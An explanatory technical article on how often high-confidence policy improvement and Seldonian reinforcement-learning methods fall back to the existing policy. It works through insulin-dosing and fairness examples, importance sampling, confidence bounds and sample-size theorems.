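# How often high-confidence policy improvement falls back to the existing policy

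## What a high-confidence method returns when the data are not enough

High-confidence policy improvement is a family of methods that change an automated decision rule only when recorded data show, at a confidence level the user has chosen, that the change is good enough. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system makes a series of decisions and receives numerical scores, called rewards, for what follows. The name comes from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, whose method is usually abbreviated HCPI. They intended it for applications where a bad rule is costly or dangerous, and tested it on real data from a system that chooses which advertisement to show each visitor to a web page.

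An ordinary learning method returns whichever policy looks best in the data, however few data there are. If the evidence is insufficient, high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) returns no new policy, and the existing one stays in use. This outcome is called a fallback, and the fallback rate is its probability over repeated datasets of the same size. Anyone considering such a method needs to know this rate, because a method that falls back nearly every time is safe but almost never improves the policy.

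### An insulin policy and its logs

In one example, from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) simulated an adult with type 1 diabetes who injects insulin before each meal. A small program called a bolus calculator works out the dose from the person's blood sugar, the size of the meal and two personal settings, CR and CF. CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, so at a CR of 10 a 60-gram meal calls for six units. CF is the amount by which one unit lowers blood sugar, and the calculator uses it when blood sugar is above the target. If CR is too high, blood sugar stays high, but if it is too low, the person injects too much insulin, which can cause hypoglycemia, a dangerous drop in blood sugar that can end in coma or death.

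A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. The baseline policy is the one already in use. In the simulation, a physician sets a range for each setting (8.5 to 11 for CR, 10 to 15 for CF), and the calculator draws one pair at random from those ranges every day. A trajectory is the record of one run of the policy, with its actions and rewards, and here each run lasts one day. The trajectory's overall score is called its return, which here is a penalty averaged over the minutes of the day. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target blood sugar and counts lows twice as heavily as highs.

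A policy's performance is its expected return, the average it would produce over endless days. Nobody can observe this average, so the physician must estimate it from a log of perhaps sixty days, in which meals vary in size and timing. Thomas and colleagues found that returns under one fixed pair of settings varied widely compared with the gap in average return between good and bad pairs. To plot these averages, they simulated 500 days for each pair, far more than a patient's log would hold.

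Testing other pairs also depends on the daily random draw. If the calculator had used the same pair every day, the log would contain no information about any other pair, so no amount of data would be enough to test one.

### Choosing a candidate and testing it

HCPI turns such a log into a decision in four steps.

1. Split the trajectories into two parts. HCPI puts one fifth into a training set and four fifths into a test set.
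2. Search the training set for a single candidate policy.
3. On the test set, compute a lower confidence bound for the candidate's performance. The method of computing it must produce a number below the true performance in at least a fraction 1 − δ of datasets, where δ (delta) is the largest error rate the user allows, often 0.05.
4. If the bound reaches the required level, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" (NSF).

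Steps 3 and 4 make up the safety test. The user sets the required level, which in the HCPI experiments was an estimate of the baseline policy's performance. The insulin study instead required that low blood sugar not become more common. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it limits the probability of breaking such user-defined constraints to δ. HCPI is the special case in which the only constraint is that performance must not drop.

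The choice of candidate policy strongly affects the fallback rate. UMass' online tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains that the guarantee holds for any candidate chosen without the test data, but that a candidate picked for performance alone will often fail the test. Both the tutorial and HCPI therefore use the training data to predict whether a policy would pass, and prefer the policy with the best estimated performance among those predicted to pass.

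With few trajectories, these forecasts are too optimistic. The search finds a policy that fits noise in the training set, so the policy looks certain to pass but then fails. The tutorial's remedy, which it calls "a hack", is to double the width of the confidence interval in the forecast. HCPI can instead limit how far the candidate may move from the initial policy. If the initial policy takes some action with probability 0.4 and the limit is 50%, the candidate must take that action with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. A tight limit makes passing more likely but restricts the possible gain, so HCPI tunes the limit by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on one part of the training set and checking on the rest.

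Even when data are scarce, the method holds some back for testing, because testing several policies on the same data can raise the error rate. Thomas and colleagues (2015) illustrate this with a search over only two policies, both tested on the whole log. Each test can wrongly pass a bad policy with probability δ, and the method errs if either test does, so its error rate can reach 2δ. At a δ of 0.05, that is 10% where the user allowed 5%. A realistic search covers far more than two policies, which can raise the error rate further. Testing one candidate once, on data that played no part in choosing it, brings the limit back to δ.

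If the list of candidates is short and fixed, an alternative is to test them all on the full log and divide δ among the bounds. The insulin study did this with 27 candidates and the baseline, so each of the 28 bounds could fail with probability of only about 0.0018. Lowering the allowed failure probability puts the bounds further below the estimates, so this method also makes candidates less likely to pass. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) addresses the same problem with language models and likewise uses bounds that hold for all its candidates at once.

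### Judging an untried policy from old logs

The safety test needs an estimate of how the candidate would have performed, but the log comes from a different policy. Importance sampling bridges the gap by reweighting. For each decision in a trajectory, take the probability that the candidate would have chosen the recorded action and divide it by the probability under the policy that did choose it. The product of these ratios is the trajectory's weight:

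weight = (candidate's probability ÷ old policy's probability), multiplied over all decisions in the trajectory.

The average of the logged returns, each multiplied by its weight, is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take.

In the insulin study, each candidate draws its settings from one quarter of the physician's region. Within that quarter, the candidate is four times as likely as the baseline to use any given pair of settings, so a day there has a weight of 4, while a day outside it has a weight of 0. Only about fifteen of sixty logged days therefore provide evidence about the candidate.

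That is a mild case, because the calculator draws its settings once a day and each weight is a single ratio. Suppose it drew new settings before each of three meals, and the candidate did the same within its quarter. A day would then count only if all three draws landed in the quarter, which happens on one day in 64, and each such day would have a weight of 64. A sixty-day log would have nearly a 40% chance of containing no days that count. Over long trajectories, most weighted returns are near zero and a few are enormous, so even a large log can hold very little evidence about the candidate.

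HCPI offers three ways to turn the weighted returns into a lower bound.

A concentration inequality is a theorem that limits how far an average can be from its true value. It holds at any sample size and assumes nothing about the distribution of the data except limits on their values. Because it must cover the worst case, the lower bound it gives tends to be far below the estimate.

Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. This assumption becomes reasonable with many trajectories but can be wrong with few, so the error rate is only approximately δ.

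The bootstrap also gives an approximate bound. It resamples the test set with replacement to create new datasets (2,000 in HCPI) and derives the bound from the spread of their averages.

The 2015 paper calls HCPI "safe" when it uses the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" when it uses the t-test or the bootstrap. Later papers call these "Seldonian" and "quasi-Seldonian". To compare the bounds, Thomas and colleagues computed 95% lower bounds for the mean of a skewed distribution that resembles weighted returns, at sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, with 100,000 trials. The concentration bound was never wrong in these trials. The t-test's error rate was below the allowed 5% in small samples and approached it in larger ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. A user who allows 5% errors but chooses the concentration bound therefore gets more safety than they asked for,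 and the method falls back to the existing policy more often.

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) still uses the basic method. It fixes its set of candidates first, then tests them on fresh trajectories with importance sampling and a concentration inequality.

### Baseline, "No Solution Found", or a mixture

Papers describe at least three different outcomes in similar words.

Some methods return the baseline policy itself. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* describes a method for choosing how many answers a language model should generate before a scoring rule picks one. The baseline is to generate one answer, and the method keeps it unless the lower bound on the improvement from generating some larger number is above zero.

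When the data are not enough, HCPI and the Seldonian algorithms return the message "No Solution Found" (NSF) instead of a policy. If a policy is already in use, the practical result is the same as keeping that policy. For example, a patient stays on the physician's settings. If no policy is in use, somebody still has to decide what to do, and Thomas and colleagues (2019) concede that the framework may not suit such cases.

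The difference also affects reported averages. If each fallback counts as the baseline's performance, the average starts at the baseline's level and rises as solutions become more common. If the average leaves out runs that found no solution, it can look excellent even at a dataset size where the method almost never finds one. The insulin study plotted both averages.

The third outcome is a partial fallback, in which a new policy keeps the baseline only for some situations. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) as departing from the baseline only where there are enough data. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines a partial fallback with a full one. Its learner can abstain on individual patients or customers, and the baseline is used for those people.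 The combined policy must then pass a safety test on held-back data. If no version passes, the method returns no new policy.

NSF can mean either that there are too few data or that no acceptable policy exists. Thomas and colleagues note that a user who imposes contradictory constraints should get NSF with high probability, and more data will not help. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, use "??" when the algorithm is not confident of any answer and "0" when it is confident that no improving policy exists. In most other work, a persistently high fallback rate could have either explanation.

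### Three curves against dataset size

The standard way to report these results is with three plots, each showing the amount of data on the horizontal axis. The *Overview* in the documentation for the Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for running such algorithms, defines the plots as follows.

- Performance is the quality of the returned solution, measured on data that stand in for the truth. The library skips this measurement for runs that end in NSF.
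- The solution rate is the probability that the method returns a solution. The fallback rate is one minus this.
- The failure rate, here called the error rate, is the probability that the method returns a solution that in truth violates the requirement.

Each run on a dataset either returns a solution or doesn't, so estimating how often the method returns one takes many datasets of each size. For reinforcement learning, the library creates these datasets by generating new trajectories with the old policy. For prediction problems, it resamples the original dataset with replacement, which only approximates collecting new data.

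*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which the task is to predict house prices with similar accuracy in two zip codes. Standard linear regression always returns a model, but that model always violates the fairness requirement. The Seldonian algorithm never violates the requirement, but it returns no model until it has roughly 1,000 data points.

Other authors plot much the same curves under different names. Sawarni and colleagues report a "mistake rate", which is the error rate, and an "improvement rate", which is the probability of returning a policy strictly better than the baseline. The improvement rate is slightly stricter than the solution rate, which also counts bad policies returned by mistake. Bastani and colleagues call wrong answers false positives and abstentions false negatives.

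Of the three curves, the guarantee covers only the error rate, and a low error rate alone is little evidence that an algorithm is useful. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF has an error rate of zero at every dataset size. Thomas and colleagues call such an algorithm "trivially Seldonian", and only the solution rate shows that it never returns a solution.

When the solution rate is low, a method can have a small error rate even if most of the policies it returns are worse than the baseline, because the error rate counts all runs, including those that return nothing. Suppose 1,000 clinics each apply a method to their own logs, 60 get a new policy, and 45 of those policies are worse than the baseline. The error rate is 4.5%, within a limit of 5%, but three out of four clinics that changed their policy are worse off. This can happen when data are so scarce that most candidate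 policies are bad, and most of the few that pass the method's test do so by mistake.

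## Calculating how often the safety test will fail

A candidate policy that is better than the baseline can still fail the safety test, because chance variation in a small test set can hide the improvement. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early paper on Seldonian algorithms, describes the designer's job as finding an algorithm that keeps the guarantee but returns "No Solution Found" less often. For a fixed candidate, a short formula gives the probability of failing the test and shows what a designer could change to lower it.

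### One fixed candidate

The candidate's true gain, Δ, is the amount by which its performance exceeds the required level. Each test trajectory's weighted return minus the required level is a noisy estimate of Δ. If these estimates have standard deviation σ, their average over m test trajectories has a standard error of σ/√m.

A normal-theory test, such as the t-test in HCPI or the test that Sawarni and colleagues use, subtracts z standard errors from the average. It passes the candidate if the result is at least zero. The multiplier z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.645 when δ is 0.05. With enough trajectories, the average follows a bell curve centered on Δ, so the test fails with probability

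fallback rate = Φ(z − Δ√m/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the candidate's true gain Δ is 0.05, and σ is 0.5. As in HCPI, 80% of the log goes to the test. With 100 trajectories in the log, m is 80 and Δ√m/σ is 0.89. The fallback rate is then Φ(1.645 − 0.89), or about 77%, even though the candidate is better than the existing policy. The rate falls to 36% with 500 trajectories, 12% with 1,000 and 1% with 2,000.

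The formula depends on the gain and the noise only through their ratio, Δ/σ. Halving the gain has the same effect as doubling the noise, and either one quadruples the number of trajectories needed for a given fallback rate. Bastani and colleagues use the same two quantities in their sample-size theorems, as a smallest effect and a largest variance.

The choice of δ matters less. With 1,000 trajectories, the fallback rate in the example is 6% at a δ of 0.10, 12% at 0.05 and 31% at 0.01. Testing several candidates on the same data also raises z. Dividing a δ of 0.05 among the 28 bounds of the insulin study raises z from 1.645 to about 2.91.

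If the candidate performs exactly at the required level, Δ is zero and the fallback rate is 95% at every dataset size. If the candidate is worse, the rate is above 95% and approaches 100% as the dataset grows. More data lower the fallback rate only if the search has found a policy that is truly better than the required level.

These figures assume that the candidate is fixed before anyone looks at the test data and that the trajectories are independent. They also assume that the required level is a known number, whereas in HCPI's experiments it was an estimate of the baseline's performance. The future must also resemble the past, and Thomas and colleagues note that their guarantees are only approximate when it does not, such as when website visitors' behavior drifts over time. Finally, the average must be close to normally distributed, which is the assumption most likely to fail when importance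 weights are large.

### Bounds that do not assume normality

A concentration inequality avoids the normal assumption, but it lowers the bound and so raises the fallback rate. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality. If all values lie in a range of width b, it subtracts

b√(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

from the average. This margin depends only on the range, so it is equally wide for values that barely vary and for values that jump between the two extremes.

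Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that also uses V, the variance measured in the sample:

lower bound = average − √(2V ln(2/δ)/m) − 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)).

The middle term, like the margin of the normal test, is a multiple of the standard error. At a δ of 0.05 it equals 2.72 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for the normal test. The last term covers the possibility that the sample missed some extreme values. It shrinks in proportion to 1/m, faster than Hoeffding's margin, but grows in proportion to the range.

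We can compare bounds by how many test trajectories each needs to pass the same candidate half the time. With a gain of 0.05 and a σ of 0.5, the normal test needs about 270. The empirical Bernstein bound needs about 1,050 if the values have a range of 1, and about 3,300 if they have a range of 10. Hoeffding's inequality needs about 600 at a range of 1, but about 60,000 at a range of 10.

Hoeffding does better than Bernstein at a range of 1 because 0.5 is the largest standard deviation possible in that range, so measuring the variance gains nothing.

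A range of 10 is realistic even for a single decision. If the old policy gave every action a probability of at least 0.1, an importance weight can be as large as 10, and so can a weighted return. Sawarni and colleagues assume more generally that every treatment had a probability of at least κ (kappa), so no weight exceeds 1/κ.

The table gives the fallback rate for the same candidate, again with 80% of the log used for testing.

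| Trajectories in the log | Normal test | Empirical Bernstein, range 1 | Empirical Bernstein, range 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 500 | 36% | 94% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 69% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20% | over 99% |
| 5,000 | under 1% | under 1% | 19% |

The Bernstein columns still rely on a normal approximation for how often the average clears the bound, and on the sample variance being close to the true one. The bound's guarantee needs neither assumption. With 1,000 trajectories and a range of 1, a user who wants that guarantee would keep the old policy 69% of the time instead of 12%.

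Newer bounds reduce this drawback. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) builds confidence intervals from a gambling game. When the game is applied to a safety test, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the candidate's gain is above zero. Each trajectory multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λX, where X is the estimated gain from that trajectory and λ (lambda) is the size of the stake. If the true gain is zero or less, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A test that passes the candidate when the gambler reaches 20 units therefore has an error rate of at most 5% at any sample size.

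In the running example with a range of 1, each estimated gain is equally likely to be +0.55 or −0.45. The best fixed stake is about 0.2, which makes the gambler's money grow by about 0.5% per trajectory. The money reaches 20 units after about 600 trajectories, whereas the empirical Bernstein bound needs 1,050. This is a best case, because a real gambler would have to learn the right stake from the data.

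The betting test's advantage over the Bernstein bound is larger when the possible range of values is much wider than their actual spread. If values could be as high as 10 but the actual gains stayed the same, the betting test would still need about 600 trajectories, while the Bernstein bound would need 3,300. This is because the stake only has to be small enough that the worst loss cannot bankrupt the gambler. Weighted returns cannot fall below zero, so the worst loss is limited however large the weights can be. The betting test does need more trajectories when gains are rare and very large, because one big win adds less to the gambler's long-run growth than many small wins with the same total.

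Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found in simulations that betting intervals were much narrower than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein intervals. In one comparison, which used a skewed distribution between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, the betting intervals adapted to both the small variance and the skew. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) shows that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting, each with its own rule for setting the stakes. Better rules can therefore tighten the interval without new assumptions about the data. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* offers a betting bound as an alternative for its safety test because such bounds are often tighter for skewed data.

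### Long trajectories

So far σ has been a given number. In practice it depends on how much the candidate differs from the old policy and on how many decisions each trajectory contains.

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the candidate chooses the first action with probability 0.9. At each step, the candidate's probability divided by the old policy's is 1.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second. The two actions are equally likely in the log, so the average ratio is 1. The average squared ratio, or second moment, is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64.

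A trajectory's weight is the product of its ratios. After ten steps the average weight is still 1, but the second moment is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141, so the standard deviation is about 11.8.

If every return is close to 0.5, the weighted returns have a standard deviation of about 5.9. For a candidate with a gain of 0.05 to pass half the time, a normal test would need about 38,000 test trajectories. It would need about 170 with one decision per trajectory and more than five million with twenty. The largest possible weight also grows, to 357 after ten steps, so the empirical Bernstein bound would need about 210,000 trajectories.

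These figures assume that the two policies differ by the same amount at every step. Where they agree, the ratio is 1 and adds no variance, so a candidate that changes only one of ten decisions is about as easy to test as a candidate in a one-decision problem.

The ten-step example also shows why the normal formula can underestimate the failure rate in small samples. Trajectories with at least nine of the candidate's preferred actions make up only 1% of the log but account for 74% of the expected weight. A sample of 30 trajectories has a 72% chance of containing none of them. The average is then usually far too low, and the candidate fails the test.

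One such trajectory does not help much. If a single huge value dominates a sample, the average and its standard error are almost equal, so subtracting 1.645 standard errors leaves a negative number. The sample needs at least three huge values of similar size before the lower bound rises above zero. Thomas (2015) notes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that covers HCPI in more detail, that the t-test tends to be overly conservative with such data. As a result, HCPI falls back to the existing policy more often than the formula predicts.

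For concentration inequalities, the range of the weighted returns is an even bigger problem than their variance. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared several bounds on 100,000 simulated trajectories of twenty steps each, using a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must get up a hill. True performance had to lie between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but one could have exceeded a billion, since a ratio of about 2.9 at each of the twenty steps multiplies to more than that.

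Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703. Both are correct but useless, because performance cannot be below zero. A safety test using either bound would have rejected the policy being evaluated, even with 100,000 trajectories.

Thomas and colleagues capped the weighted returns at a threshold c, which reduced their range from more than a billion to c. They then applied the empirical Bernstein bound to the capped values. Capping can only lower the true average, so a lower bound for the capped average is also a lower bound for the original one. On the same data, this method gave a lower bound of 0.154.

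A high threshold c leaves a wide range, but a low one removes much of the candidate's measured performance. The best value in the mountain car data was around 100. Because c must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, the method sets aside one twentieth of the trajectories to choose it. HCPI uses this capped bound for exact guarantees, which is why it can return new policies at realistic dataset sizes.

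Another approach is to reduce the variance itself. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each reward by the ratios from every step, including later steps that could not have affected it. Per-decision importance sampling uses only the ratios up to that reward. In a simulated gridworld, Thomas found that a version of this method usually had a mean squared error 1.5 to 15 times lower than ordinary importance sampling. Both estimators are unbiased, so with a normal test the number of trajectories needed would fall by the same factor.

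Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, so a few huge weights cannot push the estimate above the largest observed return. Its error was often several orders of magnitude lower still. But it is biased in finite samples, so Thomas uses it only with the bootstrap, which gives an approximate guarantee.

A method can also limit how far the candidate may move from the old policy. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* does this with a step size η (eta), which limits how much each probability can change, so no ratio exceeds 1 + η. With eleven decisions, the largest possible weight is 2,048 at an η of 1, but only 2.9 at an η of 0.1. The method also measures the gain directly, by multiplying each reward by the weight minus 1. If the candidate barely differs from the old policy, these values are close to zero, so the noise shrinks along with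 the gain.

HCPI compares the candidate's weighted returns with a fixed number, so it lacks this advantage. As the candidate approaches the old policy, its gain approaches zero but the returns vary just as much, so the fallback rate approaches 95%. A limit that is too tight can therefore cause fallbacks, as can one that is too loose.

### How the search for a candidate affects the result

The formula applies to a fixed candidate. But the training data determine which candidate is tested, so the overall fallback rate is an average over the candidates the search might pick.

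HCPI forecasts the lower bound that the test set will produce for each policy, and picks a candidate whose forecast is high enough to pass. If there is none, it tests the policy with the highest forecast.

Overfitting can inflate these forecasts. For example, if a log of 500 trajectories is split into 100 for training and 400 for testing, and σ is 0.5 as before, the estimated gain of each policy has a standard error of 0.05 on the training set. If the search covers 20 policies that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and their estimation errors are independent, the best-looking one will appear to have a gain of 0.093 on average.

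The normal test on 400 trajectories subtracts only about 0.041, so the forecast lower bound is 0.052 above the required level. The policy's real probability of passing is 5%, but this forecast makes it seem almost certain to pass. Searching over thousands of policies can produce even more misleading forecasts, although the effect is smaller because similar policies have similar errors.

When Thomas and colleagues used cross-validation in the mountain car task, the exact version of HCPI needed 400 trajectories instead of 900 to produce an improvement.

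Fallbacks can be frequent even when the forecast is perfectly accurate. Suppose an insulin policy must not make low blood sugar more common, and more aggressive settings reduce high blood sugar but cause more lows. A search for the best average score will tend to choose the most aggressive settings the constraint allows, so the candidate's forecast bound will only just meet the requirement.

At the edge, the candidate's estimated safety margin equals the amount that the test will subtract, zσ/√m. If that estimate is exactly right, substituting it for Δ in the formula gives a fallback rate of Φ(z − z) = Φ(0) = 50%. This rate is the same at any dataset size because, although more data shrink the amount that the test subtracts, the search then chooses a candidate closer to the true limit.

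UMass' tutorial fixes this by doubling the amount subtracted in the forecast. The candidate's margin is then 2zσ/√m, so the fallback rate is Φ(z − 2z) = Φ(−z) = δ. At δ = 0.05, the candidate passes 95% of the time. However, the search must stay further from the limit, which makes the candidate more cautious. This effect shrinks as data accumulate, because the extra margin is proportional to 1/√m.

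The 95% figure assumes that the margin estimated from the training data is the candidate's true margin. With one fifth of the data for training and four fifths for testing, the training estimate has twice the standard error of the test estimate. Including this error reduces the probability of passing from 95% to about 77%. With an even split, the probability is about 88%. Both figures assume that the training estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. For an overfitted candidate, the estimate is usually too high, so the candidate passes less often than these figures suggest.

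The edge effect is strongest when the user wants to maximize one quantity while limiting another. In HCPI the constraint is on performance, so a policy with higher performance satisfies it by a wider margin, other things being equal. But policies with higher estimated performance often differ more from the baseline, which makes their weighted returns noisier. The search can therefore still end at the edge, with the highest estimated performance among the policies predicted to pass.

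### Dividing the data

The share of data used for training affects the fallback rate in two opposite ways. Training on more of the data produces a better candidate and a more accurate forecast, but it leaves fewer trajectories for the test.

For the fixed candidate with a gain of 0.05 and a log of 1,000 trajectories, the normal test falls back 12% of the time if 80% of the data go to the test, 28% if half do, and 59% if one fifth do. To keep the rate at 12% with half the data in the test, the extra training data would have to raise the candidate's gain by about 26%, to 0.063. With one fifth in the test, they would have to double the gain.

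Suppose there are only two candidates, one with a gain of 0.05 and one with no gain. Their estimation errors are independent, and both have a σ of 0.5. The method picks whichever candidate looks better on the training set and tests it.

With 500 trajectories, the method returns the better candidate about 49% of the time if it uses one fifth of them for training. This falls to 45% with one twentieth, because the method too often picks the wrong candidate, and to 41% with half, because the right candidate too often fails the test. HCPI uses one fifth, which is close to the best possible here.

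With 2,000 trajectories, the test has more data than it needs, and the best share for training rises to between a third and two fifths. The choice of share also matters less. Training on two fifths of the data returns the better candidate 94% of the time, compared with 91% for one fifth.

The best share of data to use for training also depends on the bound and the search. It is smaller with a concentration inequality, which needs a larger test set than a test based on a normal approximation. Tuning a policy with many parameters takes more training data than choosing between two candidates, so the best share is then larger.

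## Theorems on the data needed to return a better policy

The power formula covers a single candidate policy with a known gain, but a theorem about a whole method must also cover the search for that candidate. The weakest useful theorem guarantees only that the method eventually stops falling back to the existing policy, while stronger ones give a number of data points that is enough for this.

### Consistency

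A method is consistent if its fallback rate goes to zero as data accumulate, provided that an acceptable policy exists. Metevier and colleagues proved in 2019 that RobinHood is consistent. RobinHood is a Seldonian algorithm for problems with one decision per person, such as whether a bank should approve a loan. The user sets a fairness constraint, for example that approval rates for men and women differ by no more than some tolerance. RobinHood then looks for the highest-reward policy that is predicted to pass a safety test for that constraint.

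The proof needs several assumptions:

- At least one policy satisfies the constraint with some room to spare.
- Estimates from the log converge to the true values. The records must be independent, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action a new policy might take.
- The confidence intervals shrink to zero width as data accumulate.
- Similar policies have similar performance, except at isolated jumps, so the estimates become accurate for all policies at once.

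The search must also find the best-scoring candidate. A poor optimizer can miss every acceptable policy and cause a fallback, however large the dataset is.

With enough data, the search stops choosing policies that break the constraint or come within a small fixed distance of its limit. The amount that the safety test subtracts also keeps shrinking, and once it is well below that fixed distance, the candidate policy almost always passes.

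The fixed distance removes the edge effect, which would otherwise keep the fallback rate above zero at every dataset size. However, it also excludes any policy that satisfies the constraint by less than that distance.

The assumption that a fair policy exists is mild for many fairness constraints, although a published NeurIPS review of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), the paper that introduced RobinHood, called it "very strong". For example, a bank that approves every applicant with the same probability has no gap in approval rates between groups, so it is strictly within any positive tolerance. The assumption is much stronger in HCPI, where the constraint is to outperform the baseline, because it means that the search can reach a policy strictly better than the existing one, which is what the user wants to find out.

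*Beyond Prediction*, by Weber, Metevier and colleagues, extends the proof to classifiers whose predictions have later consequences. In their main example, a social media platform predicts which posts will engage users but must limit the political polarization that follows. They prove that the probability of returning an acceptable model goes to one, and say their algorithm is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists, "given sufficient data".

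Neither theorem shows how much data is sufficient. The same reviewer noted that the RobinHood paper left this question open. An algorithm that returned NSF until it had a billion data points, and only then behaved like RobinHood, would also be consistent.

No single sample size is enough for every problem these theorems cover, because they allow the candidate's gain to be arbitrarily small. A theorem can give a sample size only if it also assumes a minimum gain. With a normal test and a σ of 0.5, a candidate with a gain of 0.05 needs about 1,100 test trajectories to bring the fallback rate down to 5%. A gain of 0.005 needs about 108,000, and a gain of 0.0005 needs nearly 11 million.

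### Three problems with the same data

Bastani and colleagues make such an assumption. In their model, people belong to k equally common types, and the decision is whether to treat each type. For each type, the log contains n outcomes with treatment and n without, so 2kn in total. Outcomes follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. A type's effect is its average outcome with treatment minus its average outcome without.

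They compare three problems:

1. The optimal policy problem is to find the best treatment for every type.
2. The improving policy problem is to find a policy that beats both treating everyone and treating no one. The policy may leave some types undecided, and those types get whichever treatment is the baseline.
3. The policy existence problem is to say whether an improving policy exists.

An improving policy exists exactly when treatment helps some types and harms others. Otherwise, treating everyone or treating no one is already the best choice.

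A solution to the optimal policy problem also solves the improving policy problem, and a solution to the improving policy problem determines whether an improving policy exists. Each problem is therefore at least as easy as the one before it.

An algorithm for any of these problems can return "??" instead of an answer when its confidence is too low. Bastani and colleagues call an algorithm valid if it gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ, for every population and every sample size. The probability that it returns "??" is its false negative rate, which corresponds to the fallback rate. The sample complexity is the smallest sample size n at which this rate falls to δ. If δ is 0.05, a valid algorithm with that much data gives an answer 95% of the time.

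Using one δ for both the error rate and the fallback rate keeps the theorems simple, but many users would accept a higher fallback rate than error rate. By the power formula, raising the allowed fallback rate from 5% to 20% while keeping the error rate at 5% reduces the data needed by 43%.

### Upper and lower bounds

To find an improving policy, Bastani and colleagues estimate the effect of treatment on each type. They count the direction of an effect as known if the estimate is further from zero than

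σ√(2 ln(2k/δ)/n),

where σ² is the sum of the outcome variances with and without treatment. The algorithm returns a policy once it knows of at least one type that benefits and at least one that treatment harms. If it knows the direction for all k types and they all agree, it returns "0", meaning that no improving policy exists. Otherwise it returns "??".

Let τ (tau) be the smallest relevant effect. Some type must benefit by at least τ and another must lose at least τ, or else all effects must be at least τ in the same direction. The algorithm then gives an answer with probability at least 1 − δ if

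n ≥ 8σ² ln(2k/δ)/τ².

No valid algorithm can reach that abstention rate on all such populations if

n < σ² ln(1/(6δ))/(2τ²).

Both bounds grow with σ²/τ², as in the power formula, but they can differ widely. With σ = 1, τ = 0.2, ten types and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 1,200 outcomes per type and treatment, or 24,000 for the whole log. The lower bound is 15 per type and treatment, or 300 for the whole log.

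Bastani and colleagues say the bounds for the optimal policy problem, which have the same formulas, are equal up to constants. That is true only if the number of types is fixed. With 1,000 types, the upper bound rises to about 2,100 per type and treatment, but the lower bound stays at 15. The lower bound is also weak at ordinary error rates. It falls to zero when δ reaches 1/6, although a user who accepts that error rate still needs data.

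Suppose treatment helps one of the ten types by 0.2 and harms the other nine by 0.2. By direct calculation, the algorithm above needs about 650 outcomes per type and treatment, roughly half the upper bound, to return a policy 95% of the time.

A better lower bound comes from comparing this population with one where the first type's effect is zero. No improving policy exists there, so a valid algorithm can return a policy at most 5% of the time. In the original population, it must return a correct policy at least 90% of the time, because it can abstain at most 5% of the time and be wrong at most 5%. No test can distinguish the two populations this reliably with fewer than about 210 outcomes per type and treatment.

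For this population, the best possible algorithm needs between 210 and 650 outcomes per type and treatment. If the user knew in advance which type to test, the power formula would give about 270. Most of the extra data the algorithm uses is needed to search over ten types with a cautious threshold.

### Effects near zero

Finding the optimal policy can take an arbitrarily large amount of data even when an improving policy is easy to find. Suppose nine types have effects of 0.2 in either direction, and the tenth has an effect of 0.001. The upper bound on the data needed to find the optimal policy is then about 48 million outcomes per type and treatment, because the algorithm must determine the direction of every effect. A wrong decision for the tenth type would lower the average outcome by only 0.0001. An improving policy can leave that type undecided, so 1,200 outcomes per type and treatment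 are still enough.

If the tenth effect is exactly zero, no amount of data is enough to find the optimal policy. Either choice would be correct for that type, but the algorithm cannot distinguish a zero effect from a tiny benefit, which would make not treating an error, or a tiny harm, which would make treating an error. A valid algorithm can make each error at most 5% of the time, so it must abstain at least 90% of the time at every sample size.

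Huang, Hou and Tan (2026), in *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, measured how much data such near-ties require. Their learner samples several options to find the one with the highest average reward, and it can stop once it reaches the required confidence. The user sets separate limits for wrong answers and for abstentions. The number of samples needed grows with 1/gap², where the gap is the difference in average reward between the best two options.

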